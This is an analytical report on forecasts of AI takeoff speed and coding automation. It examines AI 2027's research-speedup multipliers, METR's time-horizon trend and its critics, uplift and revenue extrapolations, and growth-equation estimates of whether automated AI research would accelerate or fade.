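Kokotajlo and Lifland use a formula to calculate the 19 years in the second step. They assume that developing AI that matches the company's median researcher will have taken about ten years of research at the 2025 rate, and that people would need another five to get from there to a Superhuman AI Researcher. The stock of research would then have grown from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. Because the next gap in skill is twice as large, they apply that factor twice. The stock therefore has to grow from 15 years to almost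 34, which takes 19 more years. They use the same method for the last step, where they judge the gap to be about one and a half times as large as the second.

Small errors therefore grow along the chain. If the five years were ten, the same formula would raise the 19 years to 60 and the last step from about 80 years to 560. (The published figure for the last step, 95 years, is the median of a simulation that varies the inputs.) At the published multipliers, the last two steps would then take almost two years instead of about five months. Lifland told AXRP that the human-only years were probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to even ask someone for such an estimate.

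The example also shows how much the forecast depends on the multipliers. Even 560 years of human work takes only 11 months when AI speeds up research by a factor of hundreds. Arguing that the multipliers will never get that high is therefore a stronger objection than arguing that the remaining discoveries are difficult.

### Where the multipliers come from

To estimate the multiplier of 25 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagine speeding up every employee 30 times. Each would have only a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median estimate was that they would work at 60% of their present speed with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more computing power, and extrapolate to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty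 times the speed at 22% effectiveness gives a multiplier of about 7. They multiply this by 3 because there are also 30 times as many workers, and by 2.5 because all of them are as good as the best. After a reduction for lack of diversity, they get 26.

AI 2027 also reaches 24 by a second method, which uses interviews in which five current and former employees of leading AI companies considered a similar workforce. But both methods use a factor of 2.5, which comes from asking eight of the authors' friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company staffed entirely by its best people would make progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median people, or 3.25 times counting research taste alone. AI 2027 also uses the 3.25 to get from 25 to 250. Every multiplier after the first therefore relies on eight people's guesses about a hypothetical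 company.

The first multiplier has a different problem, which is that multiplying separate speedups may overstate the overall speedup. When the authors extended their list of speedups from the superhuman coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, the product was 417, which they rejected as too high. The five employees' estimates for separate speedups multiplied to about 14, but they said about 5 when asked directly about the overall pace. If the list for the superhuman coder is inflated by the same factor, the first multiplier is about 2 instead of 5.

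That change alone would lengthen the first step from about five months to nearly nine. It accounts for only 4 of the 118 years of human work but almost half the calendar time, because the AI helps least at the beginning. A lower second multiplier would matter more, since the later ones build on it. If the first two multipliers were 2 and 5, and the rest were reduced in proportion, the takeoff would last about three and a half years. A second multiplier of 5 is at the bottom of the authors' 90% range for the interview-based estimate.

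Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch also expected a slower takeoff. They gave a median of 0.55 years for the first step and one year for the second, compared with the authors' 0.3 for each. Yet they thought the second step would take humans 11.5 years, less than the authors' 19. The disagreement is mostly about how much AI would help, since the forecasters' answers imply that AI would speed up the second step roughly 12 times on average, while the authors' imply about 64.

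### The authors' replies

Aschenbrenner accepted that any work AI can't speed up will limit overall progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this holds only if researchers keep running the same experiments. An AI that chose experiments ten times as valuable would make progress ten times as fast, even if each experiment took as long to run as before.

The logic is sound, but it depends on research taste continuing to improve far beyond the human level. AI 2027 estimates that the best possible AI could choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as top humans. It argues that the best researchers are much better than good ones, with no sign of a ceiling, and that it would be a coincidence if the limit were exactly the level of the best person alive. This is a fair reason to expect some room for improvement above the human range, but it gives little indication of how much. Lifland told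 AXRP that essentially nobody had studied, at least publicly, how quickly AI's research taste improves as it becomes generally more capable.

AI 2027's numbers also imply higher returns to research effort than other forecasters expected. It puts r, the measure of these returns, at about 4, whereas Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and had fallen to 1.2 by the time AI 2027 was published. AI 2027 argues that Davidson's method mainly measures how much less compute is needed to match an old result, so it undercounts abilities that older methods could never have reached with any amount of compute. It gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, who wouldn't match the best chess programs even after studying for billions of years.

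The AI 2027 forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", according to a note its authors added in December 2025. They consider this unavoidable because nobody has enough evidence to extrapolate takeoff speeds conclusively. The forecast also leaves out any growth in the company's computing power, which would make takeoff faster.

Their published 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, even assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027. The true uncertainty is wider, because the simulation varied how many years humans alone would need but treated the multipliers for AI speedup as known. The calculation makes a one-year takeoff a serious possibility, but it only weakly supports their conclusion that superintelligence would "most likely" follow superhuman coders within a year. The AI Futures Project replaced the model at the end of 2025.

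## Predicting when AI will automate coding

AI 2027's takeoff forecast starts with a superhuman coder in March 2027, so the dates in the scenario depend on when AI can take over coding. Forecasters have mostly estimated this by extrapolating time horizons, but they disagree about how to extend the trend and what time horizon AI would need to automate coding. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two alternative methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

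### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon, which measures AI's abilities by how long tasks take humans. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's results, which shows how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

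A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

A horizon of eight hours refers to the time people need for a task, and agents usually finish several times faster. METR's tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. The people METR times are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a professional's daily work. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another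 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### A faster trend and a test that ran out

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. Recent growth has been much faster. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, the doubling time was 131 days (about four months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days (about three months) for those released since 2024.

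Part of the change came from the new set of tasks. The old set gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. With the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

The new set had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. As a result, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's revised 50% horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes ran from under 3 hours to over 12. Models soon became too capable for the test to measure reliably. In the AXRP interview published in August 2026, host Daniel Filan, who worked at METR at the time of recording, gave the latest figure as 14 hours. By then METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements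 above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR extended the test in November 2026. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

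Outside statisticians are more confident in the growth rate of METR's time horizons than in the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. No one has yet tested whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

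Equal multiples of the time horizon may also represent unequal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' time horizons rose through much of this easier range after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, which could have made the recent trend look too fast. But they kept growing beyond that range, from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to Filan's figure of 14 hours.

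### From a trend to a date

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster counts the doublings between the current horizon and the horizon that automated coding would require, then multiplies by the time per doubling:

months = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon).

Suppose AI has a horizon of 16 hours, the horizon doubles every four months, and a company can hand over its coding to AI when the horizon reaches one working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon has to grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings, or 28 months. The table below shows how long it takes if one of these numbers changes, or if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

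| Case | Months if every doubling takes equally long | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours now, 4 months for the first doubling, 2,000 hours required | 28 | 21 |
| 8 hours now | 32 | 23 |
| 3 months for the first doubling | 21 | 16 |
| 7 months for the first doubling | 49 | 36 |
| 250 hours required (six weeks of work) | 16 | 14 |
| 20,000 hours required (ten years of work) | 41 | 26 |
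| 20 million hours required (10,000 years of work) | 81 | 35 |

The current horizon affects the forecast least. At the steady rate, an error of a factor of 2.3 would move the date by only five months. Using the 80% horizon instead of the 50% horizon makes a bigger difference. For Claude Opus 4.5, the forecast would start more than three doublings further back, adding over a year.

The required horizon is much harder to settle. In the forecast behind AI 2027, Jurkovic put it at a month and a half of work and Lifland at ten years, roughly the 250 and 20,000 hours in the table. At four months per doubling, this disagreement alone shifts the predicted date by about two years. Lifland chose a high figure because of the limits of METR's test. Real projects are messier than its tasks, and METR has found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic.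 An AI with a long horizon on METR's tasks may therefore have a much shorter one on a company's own code.

The doubling time may not stay constant either. Aschenbrenner noted that spending on chips can't keep growing at its present rate, and Lifland told AXRP that the same is true of research staff. But AI could also speed up progress by helping with research. The AI Futures Project therefore relates time horizon to effective compute and separately forecasts how fast effective compute will grow.

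### When each doubling comes faster

Growth is "superexponential" if each doubling comes faster than the last. Lifland's original forecast gave this a 45% chance, ordinary exponential growth 45%, and slower growth 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Lifland told AXRP that the choice was crude and simply seemed about right.

Reducing each doubling time by 10% limits how long the entire process can take. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6, the one after that 3.24, and so on. An infinite number of doublings would add up to only 40 months, so AI would reach any required horizon within that time. This is why raising the requirement from one year of work to 10,000 years adds 53 months in the table's middle column but only 14 in the last. The size of the reduction can therefore matter more than anything METR has measured.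 With a reduction of 1% instead of 10%, the 28 months in the first row would fall only to 27.

Lifland's main argument for superexponential growth is that an AI better than the best humans at essentially every task would succeed at tasks of any length. Its time horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches, so growth must become superexponential at some point. But the argument doesn't show that this will happen before AI can automate coding, as it would have to in order to affect the forecast.

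Whether the horizon would become infinite depends on how METR measures it. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, without comparing that with how often people do. Filan described a task that one person in 10,000 can do in an hour. An AI that succeeded at such tasks 30% of the time would do better than nearly everyone, but its results would count against a one-hour horizon, which requires a 50% success rate. An AI could therefore surpass people at long projects and still have a finite horizon, because it could fail more often as projects got longer.

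Lifland also argues that the longer the tasks someone can already do, the fewer new skills they need for tasks five times as long. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many separate skills, but someone who can complete a 100-year project already knows how to plan, catch mistakes and change course, so a 500-year project demands little more. This seems plausible for people, but AI models learn from examples, and far more worked examples exist for short tasks than for long ones.

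### titotal's critique

That point about examples comes from a computational physicist who writes as titotal and who examined the code behind the AI 2027 timelines forecast in June 2025. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) objects mainly to the superexponential curve. The model's first doubling took 4.5 months, so its horizon became infinite after 45 months. The 80% horizon started at 15 minutes, but any other starting length would have given the same result.

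A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035. The change could have so little effect on the most likely date because of the shape of the curve. A horizon starting at 15 minutes would reach ten years of work after about 37 months, and one starting at 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, would take about 45 months.

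titotal accepted that a formula can be useful for a few years even if it eventually breaks down, but found little reason to choose this one. The model didn't fit the past well either. It added a speedup from AI-assisted research to every curve, so even the "exponential" version grew faster than exponentially. When titotal ran the model backward, it implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI assistance had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

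Past data can't identify the right curve. titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Across six curves, each with a plausible justification, forecasts for superhuman coding ranged from less than a year away to never.

The forecasters' preferred method was supposed to start by extrapolating scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, but the code instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. titotal also found that a widely shared graph of AI 2027's prediction did not come from the model and left out the two earliest data points.

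Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model, and that one of their arguments for superexponential growth should be removed. They also promised to explain that the RE-Bench dates included their own judgement. But they defended the forecast as the "least bad" available. They argued that some of the most important influences on AI progress have no good data, so any forecast that includes them has to rely on judgement. A revised version gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Without any built-in superexponential growth, the chance was lower but still above 10%.

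*Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* agrees that titotal's demand for a close match with past data goes too far in places, since a forecaster can have good reasons to expect a trend to change. The reply makes a reasonable case for taking 2027 seriously, but not for this curve, and Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that their choice of it was "fairly arbitrary". In a later comment, titotal calculated that, on this curve, AI would eventually need about five weeks to progress from projects of 1,000 working years to projects of 10,000. The model counted AI's help with research separately, so human researchers would have to achieve this at their ordinary pace. The forecast didn't need to run that far, but even when the horizon reached the ten years Lifland required, it would already be doubling every 25 days.

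Lifland told AXRP about another mistake, discovered later. The model had exaggerated how much AI would speed up its own development before it could automate coding. If AI made research twice as fast, the model assumed that software would improve twice as fast from then on, even though improvements get harder to find. Correcting this was one reason the group's next model gave later dates.

### Has progress already accelerated?

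In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which kinds of curve best predict AI progress. It used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks;
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale;
- an index of mathematics benchmarks;
- an index based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to the earlier results on each measure, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another result and repeated this. This is a better test than checking which curve best fits all the past data, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly.

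Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. On the other three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

This supports the faster recent doubling times but not superexponential growth in particular, which would require doubling times that keep getting shorter rather than a single switch to a steeper line. The higher speed also might not last. METR's original report, which titotal quotes, suggested that training models to carry out long tasks might give only a one-time boost. But Epoch AI found that several upward-bending curves also predicted well, so its results don't rule out continued acceleration.

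The result for WeirdML suggests that the acceleration may be narrow. Companies have concentrated on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't trained for those conditions as heavily. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

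### Coding uplift and revenue

The new methods don't depend on a guess about the required horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to predict the Automated Coder milestone by extrapolating coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. Uplift is 1 when AI makes no difference, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

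Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The required uplift is easier to estimate than the required horizon, and an error in it changes the forecast less. The group's full model puts the required uplift at 32 instead of 20, which would delay the Automated Coder by only three and a half months. Superexponential growth also matters less because few doublings are left.

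Present uplift is harder to measure than the present time horizon. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 came from a METR study that METR thought had underestimated the effect. Starting from 1.04 would move the date to spring 2030. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees put their uplift at 4, which would move the date to September 2027. Filan noted that studies like METR's have become difficult to run because programmers don't want to work without AI.

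The growth rate is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but a footnote to the AI Futures Project update shows that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The earlier figure is the median answer from employees chosen from among the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, while the later one is a different kind of average from a different survey. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them, though the growth rate would still be about right if they always overestimated by the same proportion. Kokotajlo chose a slower rate than the surveys implied, partly out of deference to other researchers.

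Revenue is much easier to measure. A discussion of the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggested that AI might be close to automating coding when its revenue from coding approached the combined income of all software engineers. In the August model, Lifland and colleagues relate the leading AI developer's total revenue to its models' scores on the ECI, and find that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. They extend this relationship to the revenue they expect a company to have when it reaches the Automated Coder.

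That final figure is another guess. If revenue grew sixfold a year, which is within the range they consider most likely, a tenfold error in the figure would move the date by 15 months. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog added that competition between companies with equally good models could hold revenue down however capable the models become.

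Kokotajlo got similar dates from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their views. The methods also share a model of how fast AI improves, so an error in that model would affect all three. Lifland used the same methods but, after adjusting for what they leave out, reached a median of January 2030 for the Automated Coder, more than two years later than Kokotajlo's November 2027.

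## Diminishing returns: whether the loop speeds up or fades

People who agree on when AI will take over AI research can still disagree about whether progress will then speed up or fade, because software improvements get harder to find. To weigh this difficulty against the growth of the AI workforce, most takeoff forecasts use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to model the growth of technology across a whole economy, which is a much slower process.

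### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write the equation as

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>.

- A is software quality. It doubles when better algorithms, data or code let a company get the same result from half the computation. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is effective research labour, the amount of research work that people and AI do between them.
- λ (lambda) is the payoff from adding labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.7, they go only 1.6 times as fast, because they get in each other's way and duplicate work.
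- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a staff of constant size improves software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same staff adds a constant amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage.

While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. A company that halves the computation needed to run an AI researcher can run twice as many on the same chips, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives

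dA/dt = k<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>,

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = k<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>λ−β</sup>.

The growth rate rises with A only if the exponent λ − β is positive. So progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. If λ and β are equal, the growth rate doesn't depend on A and stays steady. If λ is smaller than β, each improvement slows the next one.

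E = kA is exact when an improvement makes AI cheaper to run. Many improvements instead make training cheaper, and companies usually spend that saving on a more capable model rather than on extra copies. Chan and colleagues assume that the gain in ability is equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, which they call potentially questionable. This assumption could easily understate the gain, since many mediocre researchers may never be able to do what one brilliant researcher can.

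### Seventeen months or fifteen years

Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from historical estimates, which makes r about 1.4. The exponent λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or 1.31, and so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency.

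The table compares their example with a fading loop that starts at the same speed. The fading loop has λ = 1 and β = 1.43, so r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 35% longer than the last.

| Doubling of software quality | Months if r = 1.4 | Months if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Third | 2.6 | 8.2 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 14.8 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 48 |
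| All nine together | 17 | 176 |

After nine doublings, software is 512 times as good. The accelerating loop reaches that point in 17 months, while the fading loop takes almost 15 years. At the end of those 17 months, progress in the accelerating loop is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The 17-month estimate is less certain than the acceleration itself, because it depends on more than r. The ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether the loop accelerates, but how sharply it does so depends on the difference between them. Halving both numbers, to 0.70 and 0.505, leaves r unchanged, but the nine doublings then take 25 months instead of 17, and progress takes 32 months to become ten times as fast. The lower value of λ is arguably more believable. With a λ of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Davidson's earlier model used 0.7 to allow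 for duplicated work.

The starting speed also matters. Chan and colleagues start the loop at today's pace, but a company that had just automated its research would gain an enormous workforce at once. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson guess that this workforce would cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software becomes about 30 times as good in ten months, even though the loop is fading. Eth and Davidson think this is very roughly as much as the best AI systems now gain in a year from software and additional hardware combined, but these gains would start from AI that could already do the work of an AI researcher.

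### Why the formula has to fail

The doubling times in the accelerating loop shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to only about 19 months. Taken literally, the equation gives infinitely good software less than two months after the ninth doubling.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes this. An equation for the growth of an animal population can fit well for years and then fail when the animals run out of food. An equation for AI progress might likewise fit over a very large range of ability before it breaks down. Economists have checked it against growth of a few per cent a year, but nobody has tested it at the speed of an automated company, whose research labour might grow by orders of magnitude within a few years.

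The equation has no limit on how much research can happen at the same time. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many copies of a star researcher couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) contrasts research with manufacturing. A company that doubles everything in a factory can at least make twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that make the same discovery have made only one. The benefit of a larger workforce therefore depends on how well an organisation can divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. If AI improves this ability as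 fast as it adds researchers, the usual condition on r still holds. If the ability improves more slowly, the explosion is slower, or the loop settles into steady growth at a higher rate than before.

Returns must also fall eventually, because there is a physical limit to what software can achieve on a fixed stock of chips. At that limit r would be 0, since more research wouldn't help. Like Aschenbrenner, Forethought takes the efficiency of human learning as a sign that software could improve well beyond the first fully automated researchers. This argument makes several more doublings likely, but it is too imprecise to show whether the number is closer to ten or thirty.

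### What the time between rounds changes

Jones's equation allows only a few shapes of growth, and Ord shows that others are possible. The table gives some of them.

| How dA/dt depends on A | Path of A over time | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Straight line | No |
| √A | Grows with the square of time | No |
| A | Exponential | No |
| A × log A | Doubly exponential, with an exponent that itself grows exponentially | No |
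| A<sup>1.39</sup>, as in the 17-month example | Hyperbola that rises toward a vertical line | Yes |

In Jones's equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. If A instead grows at Ord's rate of A × log A, it accelerates forever without reaching infinity. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the population grew, by picking up ideas from the others. It is a narrow case in a continuous equation, but Ord argues that it becomes the normal case when the model includes the time it takes to go around the loop.

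The continuous equation assumes that every improvement feeds back into research instantly. In practice, the feedback comes in rounds, and Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. For AI, it ranges from seconds, when a model rewrites the software around it, to months, when a company trains a new model from scratch.

If every round takes the same time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite improvement, so A can't become infinite by then, however large the improvements are. A can become infinite in finite time only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. Rounds of one month, half a month, a quarter of a month and so on add up to two months, so infinitely many fit into that time. Rounds of one month, half a month, a third of a month, a quarter of a month and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their total grows without limit. If the rounds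 do shrink fast enough, A becomes infinite even if each round adds only the same small amount.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can shrink toward zero. If they reach a floor and each round still improves AI by the same factor, an intelligence explosion would begin at the human pace and accelerate as AI took over the work and shortened the rounds. It would then settle into much faster exponential growth and level off as AI approached some ceiling.

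A minimum time per round can make a large difference well before progress would become infinite. Suppose each round in the 17-month example doubles software quality and no round can take less than a month. The first six doublings take as long as before, and after that software doubles every month, about 4.5 times today's pace. If the minimum is three months, which is about how long the largest training runs take, the pace never exceeds 1.5 times today's. For progress to be ten times as fast as it is now, each three-month round would have to improve software about a hundredfold. How far companies can avoid such waits is therefore as important as r.

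The same reasoning makes an explosion hard to recognise while it is happening. If AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, someone using the standard equation would conclude that it was on course to become infinite in a finite time. Ord shows that this pattern could continue forever without that happening. Conversely, a slow stretch doesn't rule out a later explosion. A measured r above 1 is only limited evidence for continued acceleration. Ord suggests that governments consider making leading companies report their generation times as well.

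Whether progress appears to be accelerating can depend on the units used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, which means their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A loop whose progress curve never turns vertical is not necessarily safe, because a constant tenfold speedup would still put a decade of progress into each year.

### Estimating r from history

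Researchers estimate r from the period when people did the research. If software improves at a steady rate, the equation implies that r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if research effort doubles twice while software quality doubles three times, r is 1.5.

Forethought collected estimates that Epoch AI had made in this way. For computer vision, the median was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. The chess estimate is the lowest, but it comes from one of the best records. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that frequent measurements over time are rare in software research,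 and that chess is an exception because programs have ratings. However, chess engines are very different from language models, so the 0.8 doesn't count for much against the other estimates.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted the figures by judgement. They thought r might be up to twice as high if it included improvements made after a model's main training, and up to twice as high again if it included abilities that no earlier system had. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4. They cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing, and a software feedback loop would run without that growth.

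Ho and Whitfill produced the estimates that Chan and colleagues use. They compared growth in the number of published papers with estimated software progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates of r ran from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold, but the intervals for the other two fields started below it, at 0.73 and 0.38.

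These intervals understate the uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume that progress was steady. They say the data can't determine λ and β precisely on their own, but they hope the ratio is more reliable. The 17-month figure depends on both values, which is another reason to doubt it.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight in research effort, based on its share of OpenAI's research budget. These figures give an r of about 0.96. That is below the threshold of 1, while the paper-based estimate for language models was above it, but 0.96 is too close to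 1, and its inputs too rough, to favour a fading loop.

### What the estimates get wrong

The most worrying possibility is that these estimates of r are too high because, like Aschenbrenner's rough figure, they credit researchers with progress that came from buying more chips. Some of that progress would have come from having more chips for experiments. If computing power is a separate input to discovery, Ho and Whitfill's correction for a fixed stock of chips cuts their estimates by two-thirds and puts all of them below 1.

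Some methods also become more valuable as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Ho, describes experiments comparing a modern Transformer with the older kind of network it replaced. For the same result, the Transformer needed about a sixth of the computation in a tiny training run and one twenty-sixth in a run 30 times as large. Extrapolated to the size of recent training runs, the advantage exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from two changes, the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Much of what looks like a steady flow of discoveries may therefore be the growing benefit of two old ones, and that benefit would stop growing if companies stopped scaling up. However, the experiments were small, and the 20,000-fold figure comes from extrapolating their results across five orders of magnitude.

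Other omissions make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and leave out much of what companies do afterwards. Much of the ability of reasoning models comes from that later training. In 2026, Ho's best guess was that all software progress came to about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, whereas the earlier estimates of r had assumed threefold. Ho thought the correction should raise r several-fold, but in the formula above it only about doubles r, because growing tenfold takes 2.1 times as many doublings as growing threefold. The correction may be smaller still if progress sped up only recently.

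If efficiency improved tenfold a year, language models would have become a million times more efficient between GPT-2 in 2019 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho attributes much of the gap to training data that is cleaner, more carefully chosen and increasingly written by AI. Better data could help a feedback loop, since automated researchers could build better training exercises for their successors without waiting for more chips. But some of the efficiency gains come from training a small model on a larger one's output, which reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without giving the best model any new ones.

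Counting papers or authors can bias r in either direction. Counting only language researchers leaves out the computer-vision researchers who inspired residual connections, which pass information around a network's layers and are also used in the Transformer, while counting everyone in AI includes many people whose work never affected language models. Leaving out a group biases r only if that group grew at a different rate from the people counted. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than company research. If so, their figures for OpenAI overstate how fast research effort rose, and the true r is higher than 0.96.

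Ho concluded that a software-driven intelligence explosion was less likely than he had previously thought. The faster estimate of software progress made an explosion seem more likely, but the role of growing computing power outweighed it. He still gave about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, the acceleration that Aschenbrenner had forecast.

### How far and how fast

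Forethought judged it "at least decently likely" that a software-driven explosion would follow full automation if the stock of chips stayed fixed and nobody intervened. In that case, Eth and Davidson expected software to be doubling every few days or faster soon afterwards, compared with every few months in 2025.

Eth and Davidson's range for r includes much slower outcomes. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 2, the seventh takes under four days and ends about three months after automation. If r is 0.5 instead, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and software is only about 13 times as good after a year. Their example of the fast case uses an r of 3, with doublings that take 19 days, then 12, 7.6 and 4.8, but that is above the range they settled on for fixed hardware. They don't estimate how far an explosion would go before r fell below 1, and they call the uncertainty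 about its limits tremendous.

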